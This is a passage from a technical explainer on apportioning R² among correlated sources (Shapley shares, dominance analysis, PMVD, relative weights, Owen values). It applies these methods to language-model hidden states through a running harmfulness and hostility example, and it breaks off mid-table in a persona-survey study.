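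Choosing between the columns requires outside evidence, such as an experiment or knowledge of how people wrote the prompts. An analyst who can measure Z should enter it first, and the order of the other two then makes no difference. If Z is unobserved, its share depends on the assumption that it acts equally on hostility and harmfulness. Without that assumption, its share could be anywhere from 0.250 to 0.360. At each extreme, Z is indistinguishable from either hostility or harmfulness, and the split matches one of the other two columns.

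Timing can supply part of the evidence for an order. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?*, a 2024 econometrics paper, enters explanatory variables in the order in which they occur and removes from each the part that earlier ones predict. If harmfulness comes first, its coefficient is therefore its total effect, 0.600. Timing can't order variables that occur simultaneously, so they go into one block.

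Correlation strength is a poor substitute for causal knowledge when choosing the order. Grömping notes that researchers often let an automatic selection procedure choose it, and warns that the resulting shares can be quite arbitrary. Suppose the correlations with h were 0.51 for harmfulness and 0.50 for hostility. Entering the stronger one first would give harmfulness 0.260 and hostility 0.059, a more than fourfold difference that a new sample could easily reverse. The ICON method for auditing image classifiers also enters the strongest source first, so its shares need the same caution.

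### Averaging over the orders that a graph allows

Analysts usually know only part of the causal graph. They may be sure that a writer's age comes before the writer's education, but have no idea how education and tone are related. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose averaging over the orders that fit what is known. Ordinary Shapley values average a source's contribution over every order of entry. The asymmetric version gives each order a weight:

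share of a source = sum over orders of (weight of the order × rise when the source enters)

The weights add up to 1. In what Frye and colleagues call the distal approach, every order in which known causes precede their effects gets the same weight, and all other orders get zero. They apply the formula to a model's predictions, but it works equally well with R². In the running example, if w is the weight of the order with harmfulness first,

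share of harmfulness = 0.141 + 0.219w

share of hostility = 0.250 − 0.219w

If harmfulness causes hostility, w is 1. If the analyst knows nothing about direction, or knows that neither causes the other, each order gets a weight of one half. This weighting doesn't reproduce the split for a common cause unless Z is one of the sources.

Asymmetric Shapley values still add up to the total, and a source that never adds anything still gets zero. But they don't have to satisfy symmetry, the requirement that sources with identical information get equal shares. Frye and colleagues argue that this is sometimes desirable. If x1 causes x2, and x2 is just a copy of x1, one may want to give x1 all the credit.

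One demonstration of asymmetric Shapley values uses a neural network that predicts from census data whether people earn more than $50,000. It places age, sex, native country and race before the other eight variables, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, at roughly 3 percent of accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and hours worked, and the ordinary average assigns much of the credit to those variables.

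For some questions, an analyst should enter sources in the reverse of their causal order. In a simulated admissions process, Frye and colleagues let gender affect admission only through the choice of department. The college admitted 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women. Entering department before gender gave gender a share of zero, as it should if department is a fair reason for the difference. When they added a hidden referral system that favoured men, gender's share became positive. To test whether a network responds to hostility beyond what harmfulness would predict, an analyst should likewise enter harmfulness first, even if hostility causes harmfulness.

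Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal assumption negates the benefits. A correct but incomplete one can also mislead. Knowing that x1 comes before x2 doesn't justify giving x1 the whole shared part, because a common cause may have produced some or all of their correlation. A related method, causal Shapley values, tries to address this. The software package *shapr* (2025) offers both methods, and its causal version also requires users to specify whether a group of variables has unobserved common causes.

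### Token order and layer order

Language models seem to have a built-in order. In most of them, a later token can't affect the hidden state at an earlier position, and a higher layer can't affect a lower one during the same pass. This rules out some causal graphs with more certainty than education researchers ever had.

Token order doesn't rule out common causes. The words "dough" and "oven" may occur in the same text because it is a recipe, not because one led to the other. Human writers also choose early words with later ones in mind. The case for token order is stronger in text that the model generated, since the model samples each token based on the preceding ones, but the prompt still influences all of them. Token order doesn't help with sources like harmfulness and hostility, which are properties of the whole prompt.

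Layer order similarly doesn't determine an order for attention heads within the same layer. These heads process the same input in parallel, which can make their outputs correlated, but none of them affects the others, so the architecture gives no reason to enter one before another.

Even when sources have a real time order, entering them in that order can concentrate credit in a way that has little to do with importance. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings, each with 178 time steps. When they entered the steps in order, the shares fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. The recordings were arbitrary snapshots, so no part of the second was systematically more informative than another. The early steps got most of the credit because they were entered first, and entering the steps backwards would presumably have favoured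 the last ones.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a token's hidden state they could reconstruct from the hidden states of earlier tokens. They found the weighted sum of the earlier states that came closest to the token's own, which is its projection onto the space those states span. With 500 preceding tokens, this projection accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance.

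That figure is probably higher than the share context would get if it were entered first in a regression. The projection fits up to 500 weights separately for each token, using the hidden state it is meant to reconstruct. Hidden states in Google's Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random vectors would reconstruct about 22 percent of one by chance. Lubana and colleagues found much more structure in the real hidden states than in an artificial signal whose statistical properties stay constant over time. But the result measures how closely the current hidden state resembles its context, not how well context alone could predict it.

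Lubana and colleagues then trained a model to split each hidden state into a predictable part, which it builds from the context, and a novel part for the rest. Across stories, web text and computer code, the predictable part made up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction by vector length. By itself, however, it explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance, compared with 64 to 66 percent for the novel part. They attribute the difference to how slowly context changes. A component that barely changes from token to token can make a vector long while adding little to its variance. Anyone who cites this work for the claim that context accounts for 80 percent of a hidden state should therefore specify that the figure refers to vector length.

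Lubana and colleagues' split also favours context by design, because the novel part gets only what the predictable part leaves over. Context therefore gets any variance it shares with the current word. Houghton and colleagues credited the current word first, so the shared variance went to the word instead. Lubana and colleagues don't strictly enter context first, though, since their model uses the current hidden state to select which parts of the context to draw on.

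The two parts also compete during training. In some runs, especially with Llama models, the novel part suddenly took over almost all of the reconstruction from the predictable part. Lubana and colleagues fixed this by changing how the novel part selects its active features, so the division depends partly on the training method and not just on the hidden states. It also depends on depth, since the predictable part dominated the reconstruction in the middle layers but no longer did about four fifths of the way through a Llama model. Lubana and colleagues suspect that deeper layers discard context that the model doesn't need for predicting the next token.

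## Averaging over all orders: dominance analysis and Shapley shares

An analyst who has no reason to prefer one order of entry can average over all of them. Harmfulness raises R² by 0.360 when it enters first and by 0.141 when it enters second, for an average of 0.250. Hostility's average is 0.140. These averages are the sources' Shapley shares, and they add up to 0.391 because the increases in each order add up to 0.391. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) reports that researchers generally regard this as the most plausible measure of relative importance. Some still criticize it, mainly because it can give a share to a source that has no effect of its own.

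### The general formula

With k sources there are k! orders, but many of them give a source the same rise. The rise depends on which sources are already in the regression, not on the order in which they got there. The analyst can therefore average over all sets of the same size, and then over the sizes:

share of source i = (1/k) × Σ (average of R²(S and i) − R²(S) over all sets S of s other sources), summed over s = 0, 1, …, k − 1

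*A Primer on Dominance Analysis* (2024) works through a simulated example with three sources.

| Sources in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.326 |
| 3 | 0.607 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.732 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.685 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.732 |
| All three | 0.833 |

Source 1 explains 0.478 alone. It adds 0.406 after source 2 but only 0.078 after source 3, with which it correlates at 0.6, so it adds 0.242 on average when it comes second. It adds 0.101 after both. Its Shapley share is the average of 0.478, 0.242 and 0.101, or 0.274. The same steps give 0.221 for source 2 and 0.338 for source 3.

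These are the same seven regressions that commonality analysis needs. A source's Shapley share is its unique part from that analysis plus an equal fraction of every part it shares: half of what it shares with one other source, a third of what it shares with two others, and so on. In the running example, harmfulness gets 0.141 plus half of 0.219. In the suppression example, the shared part is −0.2025, so each source's share is its unique part minus half of 0.2025, which gives 0.461 and 0.101.

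Shapley shares of an ordinary R² can't be negative, because adding a source never lowers the fit on the training data. The averaging also works with adjusted or held-out R². The shares then add up to that R² for the full regression, but a useless source can get a negative share.

### Shapley's conditions and the method's many inventors

The name comes from Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how the members of a team should divide what they earn together. Shapley proved that only one rule meets four conditions:

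- The shares add up to the total.
- Two members who would add the same amount to any group of the others get equal shares.
- A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of the shares from each game.

The last condition lets an analyst apportion the R² of a hidden state one dimension at a time. The R² of the whole state is the variance-weighted average of the R² values of its dimensions, so a source's share of the whole is the same weighted average of its shares in the separate dimensions.

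The conditions don't refer to causes. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) quotes Shapley's description of the value as an assessment that rests on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". Similarly, an analyst who gives every order the same weight either doesn't know the causal order or chooses to ignore it.

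Statisticians reached the formula without game theory. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold put it in their textbook, and William Kruskal made it better known in 1987, although Grömping notes that Kruskal mainly suggested a variant whose shares don't sum to the total. In 1992 Stufken pointed out that Chevan and Sutherland's hierarchical partitioning was the Shapley value, and in 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin derived the method from game theory again. Anthony Shorrocks proposed the same averaging in 1999 to divide income inequality among its sources. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, lists another rediscovery from 2007 and traces the wish for a measure that doesn't depend on one causal path back to Dunlap and Cureton in 1930.

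Chevan and Sutherland call the Shapley share a source's "independent contribution", and call the rest of the variance it explains on its own its "joint contribution". For harmfulness these are 0.250 and 0.110. The name "independent" can mislead, because the 0.250 includes half the variance that harmfulness shares with hostility.

### The formula for two sources

For two standardised sources, Grömping averages the two sequential shares and gets

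share of x1 = β1² + β1β2ρ + ½ρ²(β2² − β1²)

With the numbers of the running example,

harmfulness: 0.2197 + 0.0615 − 0.0309 = 0.2503

hostility: 0.0479 + 0.0615 + 0.0309 = 0.1403

Each source's share includes its own squared term and half of the mixed term. The last term is a transfer from the source with the larger squared term to the other one. It arises because whichever source enters first is also credited with a fraction ρ² of the other's squared term. This extra credit is 0.079 for hostility and only 0.017 for harmfulness, so the transfer from harmfulness to hostility is half the difference, or 0.031.

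The transfer grows with the correlation. If the coefficients stay at 0.469 and 0.219, harmfulness's share of R² falls from 82 percent when the sources are uncorrelated to 64 percent at a correlation of 0.6 and 54 percent at 0.9. At a correlation of 1 it would be 50 percent. Grömping considers this a sensible precaution, because the data provide less evidence about which source matters as the two become harder to tell apart. The same transfer can give a share to a source with a coefficient of zero.

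### What dominance analysis adds

In the three-source example, source 1 has a larger Shapley share than source 2 and explains more on its own. But when source 3 is already in the regression, source 1 adds only 0.078, while source 2 adds 0.125. Somebody who already has source 3 should therefore collect source 2 next, despite its smaller share.

Dominance analysis is designed to reveal such reversals. In the version that Azen and Budescu set out in 2003, it compares sources in pairs and distinguishes three kinds of dominance:

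- **Complete dominance:** A adds more than B to every possible set of the other sources, including the empty set.
- **Conditional dominance:** A adds more than B on average at every size of regression.
- **General dominance:** A has the larger average over all sizes, which is the Shapley share.

Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance. Source 1 dominates source 2 only generally, because it adds less than source 2 when both other sources are present (0.101 against 0.148). With two sources, as in the running example, the three kinds coincide.

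RDocumentation's guide to the R package *dominanceanalysis* gives an example in which five ability tests predict a measure of general intelligence.

| Test | R² alone | Added to the other four | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.332 | 0.049 | 0.152 |
| Blocks | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.124 |
| Vocabulary | 0.265 | 0.002 | 0.096 |
| Pictures | 0.217 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| Mazes | 0.116 | 0.011 | 0.043 |

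Vocabulary has a slightly larger share than pictures, but it adds almost nothing to the other four tests because reading explains nearly the same variance. Dropping vocabulary would lower R² by 0.002, compared with 0.026 for pictures. Reading has the largest share and conditionally dominates every other test. It doesn't completely dominate pictures, though, because reading adds 0.077 to a regression that already includes vocabulary, while pictures add 0.125.

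Sampling noise can easily break complete dominance, because a single reversal is enough. The guide also analyses a survey of clerical workers, where the handling of complaints completely dominates the other five predictors of satisfaction. This recurred in 87 to 96 percent of 100 bootstrap samples, depending on which predictor it was compared with. Opportunities to learn completely dominate the remaining four predictors in the original data, but this recurred in only 32 to 47 percent of the samples.

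Grömping doesn't recommend the most detailed form of dominance analysis, because it produces a confusing number of comparisons and Grömping thinks the effort would be better spent on a model of the causal structure. That is good advice for ten sources, but for three or four blocks of sources, the full list of R² values is short enough that an analyst might as well publish it with the shares.

### Other ways to divide R²

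Several other rules also produce shares that add up to R². In the running example, they all rank harmfulness first, but the size of its share varies by rule.

| Rule | Harmfulness | Hostility | Harmfulness as a fraction of R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMVD | 0.321 | 0.070 | 82% |
| Pratt | 0.281 | 0.109 | 72% |
| Squared CAR scores | 0.264 | 0.127 | 68% |
| Relative weights | 0.250 | 0.140 | 64% |
| Shapley | 0.250 | 0.140 | 64% |

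Pratt's measure multiplies each source's coefficient by its raw correlation with the target, so harmfulness's share is 0.469 × 0.6. This splits the mixed term equally and leaves out the transfer. Hoffman proposed the measure in 1960, and Pratt justified it with axioms in 1987.

Its weakness is that shares can be negative. If the correlation between h and hostility were 0.1 instead of 0.5, hostility's coefficient would be −0.406 and its share −0.041. In the suppression example, hostility's share is exactly zero, although adding hostility raises R² by 0.2025. Defenders of the measure treat negative shares as a sign of something abnormal that the analyst should investigate. Grömping and many others reject the measure because they think a share of variance shouldn't be negative.

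PMVD, short for proportional marginal variance decomposition, is Barry Feldman's method from 2005. Like the Shapley share, it averages over all orders, but it gives them different weights that depend on the data. To find the weight of an order, the analyst takes the variance that the remaining sources still add after each step, multiplies these amounts together, and takes the reciprocal. An order therefore counts heavily if its early sources leave little for the later ones. For two sources there is only one such amount:

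1. If harmfulness enters first, hostility still adds 0.031, and the reciprocal is 32.7.
2. If hostility enters first, harmfulness still adds 0.141, and the reciprocal is 7.1.
3. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18.
4. The share of harmfulness is 0.82 × 0.360 + 0.18 × 0.141 = 0.321.

For two sources, this is the same as dividing the mixed term in proportion to the squared terms. Harmfulness gets 82 percent of R² at any correlation as long as the coefficients stay the same. With more sources, the weights can concentrate on very few orders. In one of Grömping's examples, three sources have coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.3, and neighbouring sources have a correlation of 0.5. One of the six orders then gets 83 percent of the weight.

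PMVD doesn't meet Shapley's fourth condition, because its weights change with the target. Dividing the pooled R² of a hidden state can therefore give different shares from dividing each dimension's R² and pooling the results.

CAR scores and relative weights avoid averaging over orders by first replacing the sources with uncorrelated stand-ins that are as close to the originals as possible. In the running example, each stand-in has a correlation of 0.949 with its own source and 0.316 with the other. Since the stand-ins are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with h, 0.264 and 0.127, add up to R². Squared CAR scores credit these amounts to the original sources. This is reasonable while the stand-ins resemble the sources, but the resemblance weakens as the correlation between the sources rises.

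Johnson's relative weights add a correction. Each stand-in's contribution goes to the original sources in proportion to their squared correlations with it, here 90 percent and 10 percent:

harmfulness: 0.9 × 0.264 + 0.1 × 0.127 = 0.250

With two sources, a source's relative weight always equals its Shapley share. With three or more, the two generally differ, but often only slightly. In the primer's example with three correlated sources, the relative weights computed from the printed correlations are within 0.012 of the Shapley shares.

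Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that relative weights have no sound theoretical basis and that researchers should stop using them. Chang and Chen reply that the method is one of many legitimate ways to approximate the Shapley share, since its reallocated fractions are never negative and always add up to 1. That makes the case for it mainly empirical. Chang and Chen examined the code of an influential 2004 simulation and found that it could generate impossible correlation matrices, which weakens the older evidence. In their own, broader simulations, Johnson's way of constructing the stand-ins consistently approximated the Shapley shares better than the common alternatives. An analyst with few sources can compute the shares directly instead of approximating them.

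The choice of rule also changes the shares in real data. When Grömping applied the methods to fertility in 182 Swiss provinces, every acceptable measure ranked education first. PMVD and Pratt gave education a large share and army examination results a much smaller one. Shapley shares and relative weights shifted a good part of education's share to the examination results, and CAR scores fell in between.

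### Should a source with no effect of its own get a share?

Suppose h depends only on harmfulness, with a correlation of 0.6. Let x3 be a rating of how malicious the writer seems, which correlates at 0.8 with harmfulness but has no effect on h once harmfulness is known. Its correlation with h is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It explains 0.230 of the variance in h if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley share is 0.115. x3 therefore receives nearly a third of the total explained variance of 0.360, even though its coefficient is zero.

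Feldman regarded such a source as spurious and insisted on "exclusion", the rule that a source with a zero coefficient must get a zero share. PMVD satisfies this rule by design. A source with a zero coefficient adds nothing when it enters last, so PMVD gives all the weight to the orders that put it last, and its share is zero. PMVD and Pratt's measure both give harmfulness the whole 0.360, whereas squared CAR scores would still give x3 0.072.

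Grömping replies to Feldman with the two causal diagrams described earlier. If malicious intent leads people to make harmful requests, malice affects h through harmfulness, and its sequential share in causal order is 0.230. If raters infer malice from the harmfulness of the request, its share should be zero. The Shapley share of 0.115 is halfway between these values, so it fairly reflects ignorance about which causal account is right but is wrong under either one.

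The dispute is therefore partly about what the shares should measure. Exclusion is a natural requirement if an analyst wants to know which scores the network's response depends on directly. But it can remove what the analyst is looking for if they want to know what makes prompts differ in h, including causes further back. Coleman makes a similar distinction, describing PMVD as suited to prediction and the Shapley share to explanation.

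Exclusion also offers limited protection, because it applies only when the coefficient is zero in the regression the analyst actually runs. Suppose the harm ratings have a reliability of only 0.5. As with hostility earlier, explained variance then shifts to the better-measured source, and the coefficient of the malice rating rises from zero to 0.353. PMVD would give malice 71 percent of the explained variance, more than its Shapley share of 60 percent, even though malice is the inert source that exclusion was meant to rule out.

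Grömping simulated regressions with four sources and found that PMVD shares also varied distinctly more than Shapley shares in small samples when sources were positively correlated, but varied less for sources with coefficients of exactly zero. Grömping advises using PMVD when exclusion is essential, and otherwise suggests computing both and comparing them. A large gap between the two indicates that some source gets much of its Shapley share from its correlation with others.

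### The case against averaging

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) make a more radical criticism in *Feature Importance*. They question why a source's importance should depend on all the smaller regressions, most of which predict badly, and they see no reason why the sources' importances should add up to a total. They also point out that a Shapley share has no direct interpretation. If one source's share is ten times another's, it isn't clear in what sense it is ten times as important. The drop in R² from leaving a source out does have an obvious meaning.

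They test both measures on an outcome that depends on d features, all perfectly correlated. If only the first feature has a coefficient, β, leaving it out does not reduce the explained variance, and its Shapley share is β²/d. Both measures can therefore make an influential feature look unimportant. If instead the first feature has no coefficient and all the others have γ, its Shapley share is γ²(d − 1)²/d, which can be large. (The paper gives γ²d², but that is more than the total variance explained.) These examples are somewhat unfair to the Shapley share. When features are perfectly correlated, no data can show which of them has the coefficient, as Cho and Joseph note about a similar case, so any method that works from the data alone has to treat the features alike.

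Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing the unique variance by the part of the source's own variance that the other sources can't predict. In the running example, this gives 0.141/0.64 = 0.220 for harmfulness and 0.031/0.64 = 0.048 for hostility. In a linear regression, these are the squared coefficients. They add up to 0.268, so an analyst who uses this measure is no longer dividing up the total explained variance of 0.391.

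They also consider a measure that removes the effect of correlation in nonlinear models as well as linear ones. It estimates how much worse the predictions would be without a source if that source were independent of the others. They call this correction a "Faustian bargain". It requires predictions for combinations that hardly ever occur, such as extremely hostile pancake requests, and a flexible model may be badly wrong there. In one of their simulations, where one feature was nearly a function of another, the measure came out far too low for this reason.

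Their argument is persuasive for someone who wants to know how strongly h responds to harmfulness, since a coefficient measures that better than any share. But it doesn't settle how to divide R² for someone who wants the division itself. Advocates of the Shapley share, such as Budescu, want a measure that reflects both what a source explains alone and what it adds to others, so they average over the smaller regressions.

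### Shapley effects in nonlinear models

A linear regression can miss a strong relationship. If h were the square of harmfulness, and harmfulness were distributed symmetrically around zero, R² would be zero even though harmfulness determined h completely. The Shapley formula doesn't require a linear regression, only a number for how much each set of sources explains. For nonlinear relationships, the usual choice is

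explained by S = variance of (mean of h given the sources in S) / variance of h

A set of sources can be scored by the largest fraction of variance that any function of those sources can explain. Art Owen applied the Shapley value to this score in 2014 for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum extended the idea to dependent inputs in 2016 and named the results Shapley effects.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, make the conceptual case for Shapley effects over the main alternative, a generalised analysis of variance for dependent inputs. That method can give an influential input a negative importance, below that of an input with no influence. It also breaks down if some combinations of inputs never occur, for instance if a set of prompts contains no hostile but harmless requests. Shapley effects avoid both problems. They also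 stay the same if the analyst replaces a score with its logarithm or any other reversible transformation, whereas the R² of a linear regression would change.

With interactions, a source's Shapley effect can exceed both its first-place and its last-place share. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives the example h = a + b × c, where b is independent of a and c. If all three inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, and a and c have a correlation of 0.7, then c alone explains 24.5 percent of the variance and adds 25.5 percent to the other two, but its Shapley effect is 29 percent. The effect is larger because c adds 74.5 percent when b is already present and a isn't, since b and c together determine the product, and the first-place and last-place shares don't include this contribution.

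An input the model doesn't use can still have a large Shapley effect because it is correlated with other inputs, a problem Herin and colleagues call "Shapley's joke". According to Iooss and Prieur, a large effect is therefore not evidence that the model uses an input, but an effect near zero is good evidence that the input doesn't matter, at least if it has no near copies among the others.

To deal with this, Herin and colleagues extended PMVD to nonlinear models and called the result proportional marginal effects. Cho and Joseph compare the two measures on y = x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, where x1 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9. The nearly inert x3 gets a Shapley effect of 0.2028 and a proportional marginal effect of 0.0000005. But Herin and colleagues assumed a model without noise. In noisy data, even an inert input seems to add a little, so Cho and Joseph first select the active inputs with a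 separate procedure and compute proportional effects only for those. They show that selection alone wouldn't fix the Shapley effect, because a very weak input that passes the selection can still get a large share. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) takes the same side in the dispute. It requires, at minimum, that an irrelevant input get zero importance, and checks this in simulations with ten correlated inputs.

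Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) applied Shapley effects inside neural networks in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*. They altered images in several ways at once and divided the variance of internal activations in three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18) among the alterations. Because they made the alterations themselves, they could control the sources, which is rarely possible with the tone or topic of natural text. They then masked the activations most sensitive to a given alteration and looked at how the network's predictions shifted, which gave them a partly independent check on the shares.

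### Computing the shares

Dividing R² exactly among k sources takes 2^k − 1 regressions, which is 1,023 for ten sources, 32,767 for fifteen and more than a million for twenty. With ordinary least squares, this is feasible for a fairly large number of sources, because the analyst can compute every R² from one table of correlations without going back to the data. Ridge regression with separately chosen penalties requires a new fit for each set of sources, so it becomes impractical with far fewer sources.

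Grouping related sources into blocks is again the simplest remedy. The primer describes a study with 20 predictors, five measuring health and six measuring finances. Treating each group as a single source reduces the number of sources to 11, which require 2,047 regressions.

If grouping isn't enough, the analyst can sample orders at random, record each source's rise in every sampled order, and average. The estimates still add up to R² exactly, because the rises in each order do. If a source's rise varies between 0.02 and 0.30, its standard deviation is at most 0.14, so 1,000 random orders estimate the average with a standard error below 0.005. For 20 sources, this takes at most 20,000 regressions instead of about a million.

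Larger datasets require more sampled orders to keep the error from sampling orders small compared with the statistical error. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that the number of sampled regressions has to grow in proportion to the number of observations. With nonlinear models, that can mean thousands of refits. For a computer simulation that the analyst can run at will, the method of Song, Nelson and Staum samples many random orders, makes a very crude estimate for each from as few as three runs, and averages out the noise. *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* (2020) instead approximates the nonlinear model with a linear one, for which the effects of normally distributed inputs have an exact formula.

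PMVD is harder to approximate. A recursive formula reduces the computation from k! orders to 2^k values of R², but Coleman doubts that sampling can reduce it further, because every weight depends on the others. The method was patented in the United States, so Grömping's R package relaimpo offered it only to users in other countries.

The R package hier.part, which many ecologists use to compute Shapley shares (they call the method hierarchical partitioning), is reliable only for up to nine predictors, according to Grömping's 2015 review, and doesn't run with more than twelve. A simple test for any such program is to enter the same sources in a different order, which should leave every share unchanged. In Grömping's simulations, percentile bootstrap intervals for Shapley shares were sometimes too narrow, missing the true value up to about twice as often as they should.

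## What goes wrong when shares must add up to the total

Shapley shares must add up to R², as must the shares from most alternative methods. If one source's share rises while R² stays the same, another's has to fall, even if nothing about the second source has changed. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023), which proposes scores without this constraint, argues that methods with it basically measure a feature's importance relative to the other features. The shares therefore depend on which other sources are included.

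### Copies of the same source

Suppose a dataset contains the harm rating twice, under two names, and the analyst enters both columns. The regression explains exactly as much as before, but the Shapley shares change:

| | One harm column | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each harm column | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.065 |
| All harm columns together | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.323 |
| Hostility | 0.140 | 0.104 | 0.067 |

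Hostility adds 0.250 if it enters before every harm column and 0.031 if it enters after any of them. It enters before all of them in half of the orders when there is one harm column, in a third when there are two, and in a sixth when there are five, so adding copies of the harm column lowers hostility's share towards 0.031. With five harm columns, a ranked list would still put hostility at the top because its share is larger than that of any single harm column, although the harm columns together have nearly five times its share.

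The network is the same in all three cases. Hostility still explains 0.250 by itself and 0.031 on top of harmfulness, because these numbers don't have to sum to a total. Copying does reduce the unique variance of each harmfulness column to zero. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that estimating the importance of one variable among perfect copies should be impossible, and prefers a measure whose confidence interval would then be infinitely wide.

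Requiring shares to add up to R² doesn't always cause this problem. Pratt's measure meets that requirement and allows negative shares. It gives hostility 0.109 however many harm columns there are, because hostility's coefficient and its correlation with h stay the same. Grömping lists a related requirement, that recombining the variables within a group shouldn't change the group's share, and finds that only Pratt's measure meets it. Grömping doesn't think other measures should have to meet it, since recombining variables also changes their correlations with the rest.

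Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but near copies are more common. Examples include three raters' scores for the same prompts, or separate ratings of danger, illegality and harm. Near copies affect the shares in much the same way as exact ones, and deleting them may lose some information.

### Grouping, and who chooses the groups

The usual fix is the Owen value. The analyst groups related sources and averages only over the orders in which each group's members enter consecutively. With two harm columns and hostility, this removes the two orders in which hostility enters between the harm columns. Hostility comes first in two of the remaining four orders and last in the other two, so its share is again 0.140, and each harm column gets 0.125.

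*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to measures of this kind, describes the result as a two-step division, first among groups and then within each group. An analyst who doesn't need shares for individual columns can get the same group totals by treating each group as one source.

Adding up the ordinary Shapley shares of a group's members is different from calculating the group's share as one source. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* lists as a property of the Shapley value that two variables treated as one get the sum of their separate shares. The two harm columns are a counterexample, because their separate shares add up to 0.287 but they get 0.250 as one source. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* distinguishes the two calculations, noting that merging variables changes the contributions of the other variables, while adding up the merged variables' separate scores doesn't.

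The Owen value requires the sources to be grouped, and the regression doesn't supply the groups. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, recommend it for dividing R² when the groups come from outside the analysis. Their earlier working paper, *Decomposing R2 with the Owen value* (2011), states explicitly that this requires prior knowledge. Two copies of one column are easy to group, but a rating of malice is harder because it could belong with harmfulness, as part of what a person wants, or with hostility, as part of how the person sounds.

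Suppose malice correlates at 0.8 with both harmfulness and hostility but has no effect on h of its own. R² is still 0.391, and the shares are

| | No groups | Malice grouped with harmfulness | Malice grouped with hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.181 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Hostility | 0.096 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Malice | 0.114 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Hostility gets 34 percent of the explained variance with one grouping and 20 percent with the other. An analyst should therefore choose the groups before seeing the shares, and report the results for any other reasonable grouping.

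### Sources missing from the list

Leaving out a source is the opposite mistake and is harder to notice. If the analyst in the running example never measures hostility, harmfulness gets the full 0.360. Of the 0.140 that hostility would have received, 0.110 goes to harmfulness and 0.031 becomes unexplained variance. If the two sources were uncorrelated, all of hostility's share would become unexplained and harmfulness's share of the variance of h would stay the same.

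Credit can also move to a source that has no effect. In the example with malice, suppose the analyst has ratings of hostility and malice but not of harmfulness. R² falls to 0.313. Malice's share rises from 0.114 to 0.183 and hostility's from 0.096 to 0.130, while the other 0.078 of harmfulness's former share becomes unexplained. Malice now has 58 percent of the explained variance, even though changing malice alone would not change h.

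PMVD does not prevent this problem, even though it gives no share to a source with a zero coefficient. When harmfulness is missing, malice has a coefficient of 0.417, and PMVD gives it 86 percent of the explained variance.

The shares add up to R² whether or not harmfulness is included, so you can't tell from the total that a source is missing. It helps to add plausible sources one at a time and see which existing shares change. If a share drops sharply when a new source is added, part of it was credit for that source, or for something correlated with both.

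### Percentages that leave out the unexplained part

Researchers often divide the shares by R² so that they add up to 100 percent. The running example then becomes "64 percent harmfulness, 36 percent hostility", which omits the 61 percent of h's variance that the two sources leave unexplained. Many readers will wrongly conclude that the two sources account for h.

Owen and Prieur point out that one can treat the error in a regression as one more variable, with a coefficient of 1. Since the error is independent of the sources, its share is the unexplained variance. The shares are then 25 percent for harmfulness, 14 percent for hostility and 61 percent for the error. They still add up to 100 percent, and R² is the sum of the first two, 39 percent.

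Dividing by R² also makes comparisons unreliable. Suppose that in a later layer, harmfulness and hostility have correlations with h of 0.4 and 0.24. Hostility's coefficient is then zero and R² is 0.16. Harmfulness explains less than before, both by itself and when added to a model that already includes hostility, and its Shapley share falls from 0.250 to 0.131. But 0.131 is 82 percent of 0.16. A chart of percentages by layer would therefore show harmfulness rising from 64 to 82 percent, even though its contribution fell by almost half.

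### A study of personas, and a problem with rescaling

Something similar happens in real data. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to answer 15 attitude questions in the role of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each prompt listed 31 attributes of one respondent: country, nine facts about life situation such as age and health, and 21 personal values such as caring for nature. The target here is an answer, not a hidden state, but the method is the same.

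The attributes predicted the models' answers much better than the human respondents' answers. To compare the two, Suchecki and Florès measured explained variance in units of the variance of human answers and got 0.192 for humans, 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. They used Shapley shares to divide each total among the attributes, then added up the shares within three blocks. Each cell gives the block's average percentage of the explained variance, followed by the amount.

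| | Humans | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32.3% (0.060) | 13.8% (0.087) | 8.9% (0.037) |
| Life situation | 30.6% (0.059) | 33.4% (0.221) | 21.2% (0.081) |
| Values | 37.1% (0.072) | 52.9% (0.310) | 69.9% (0.351) |

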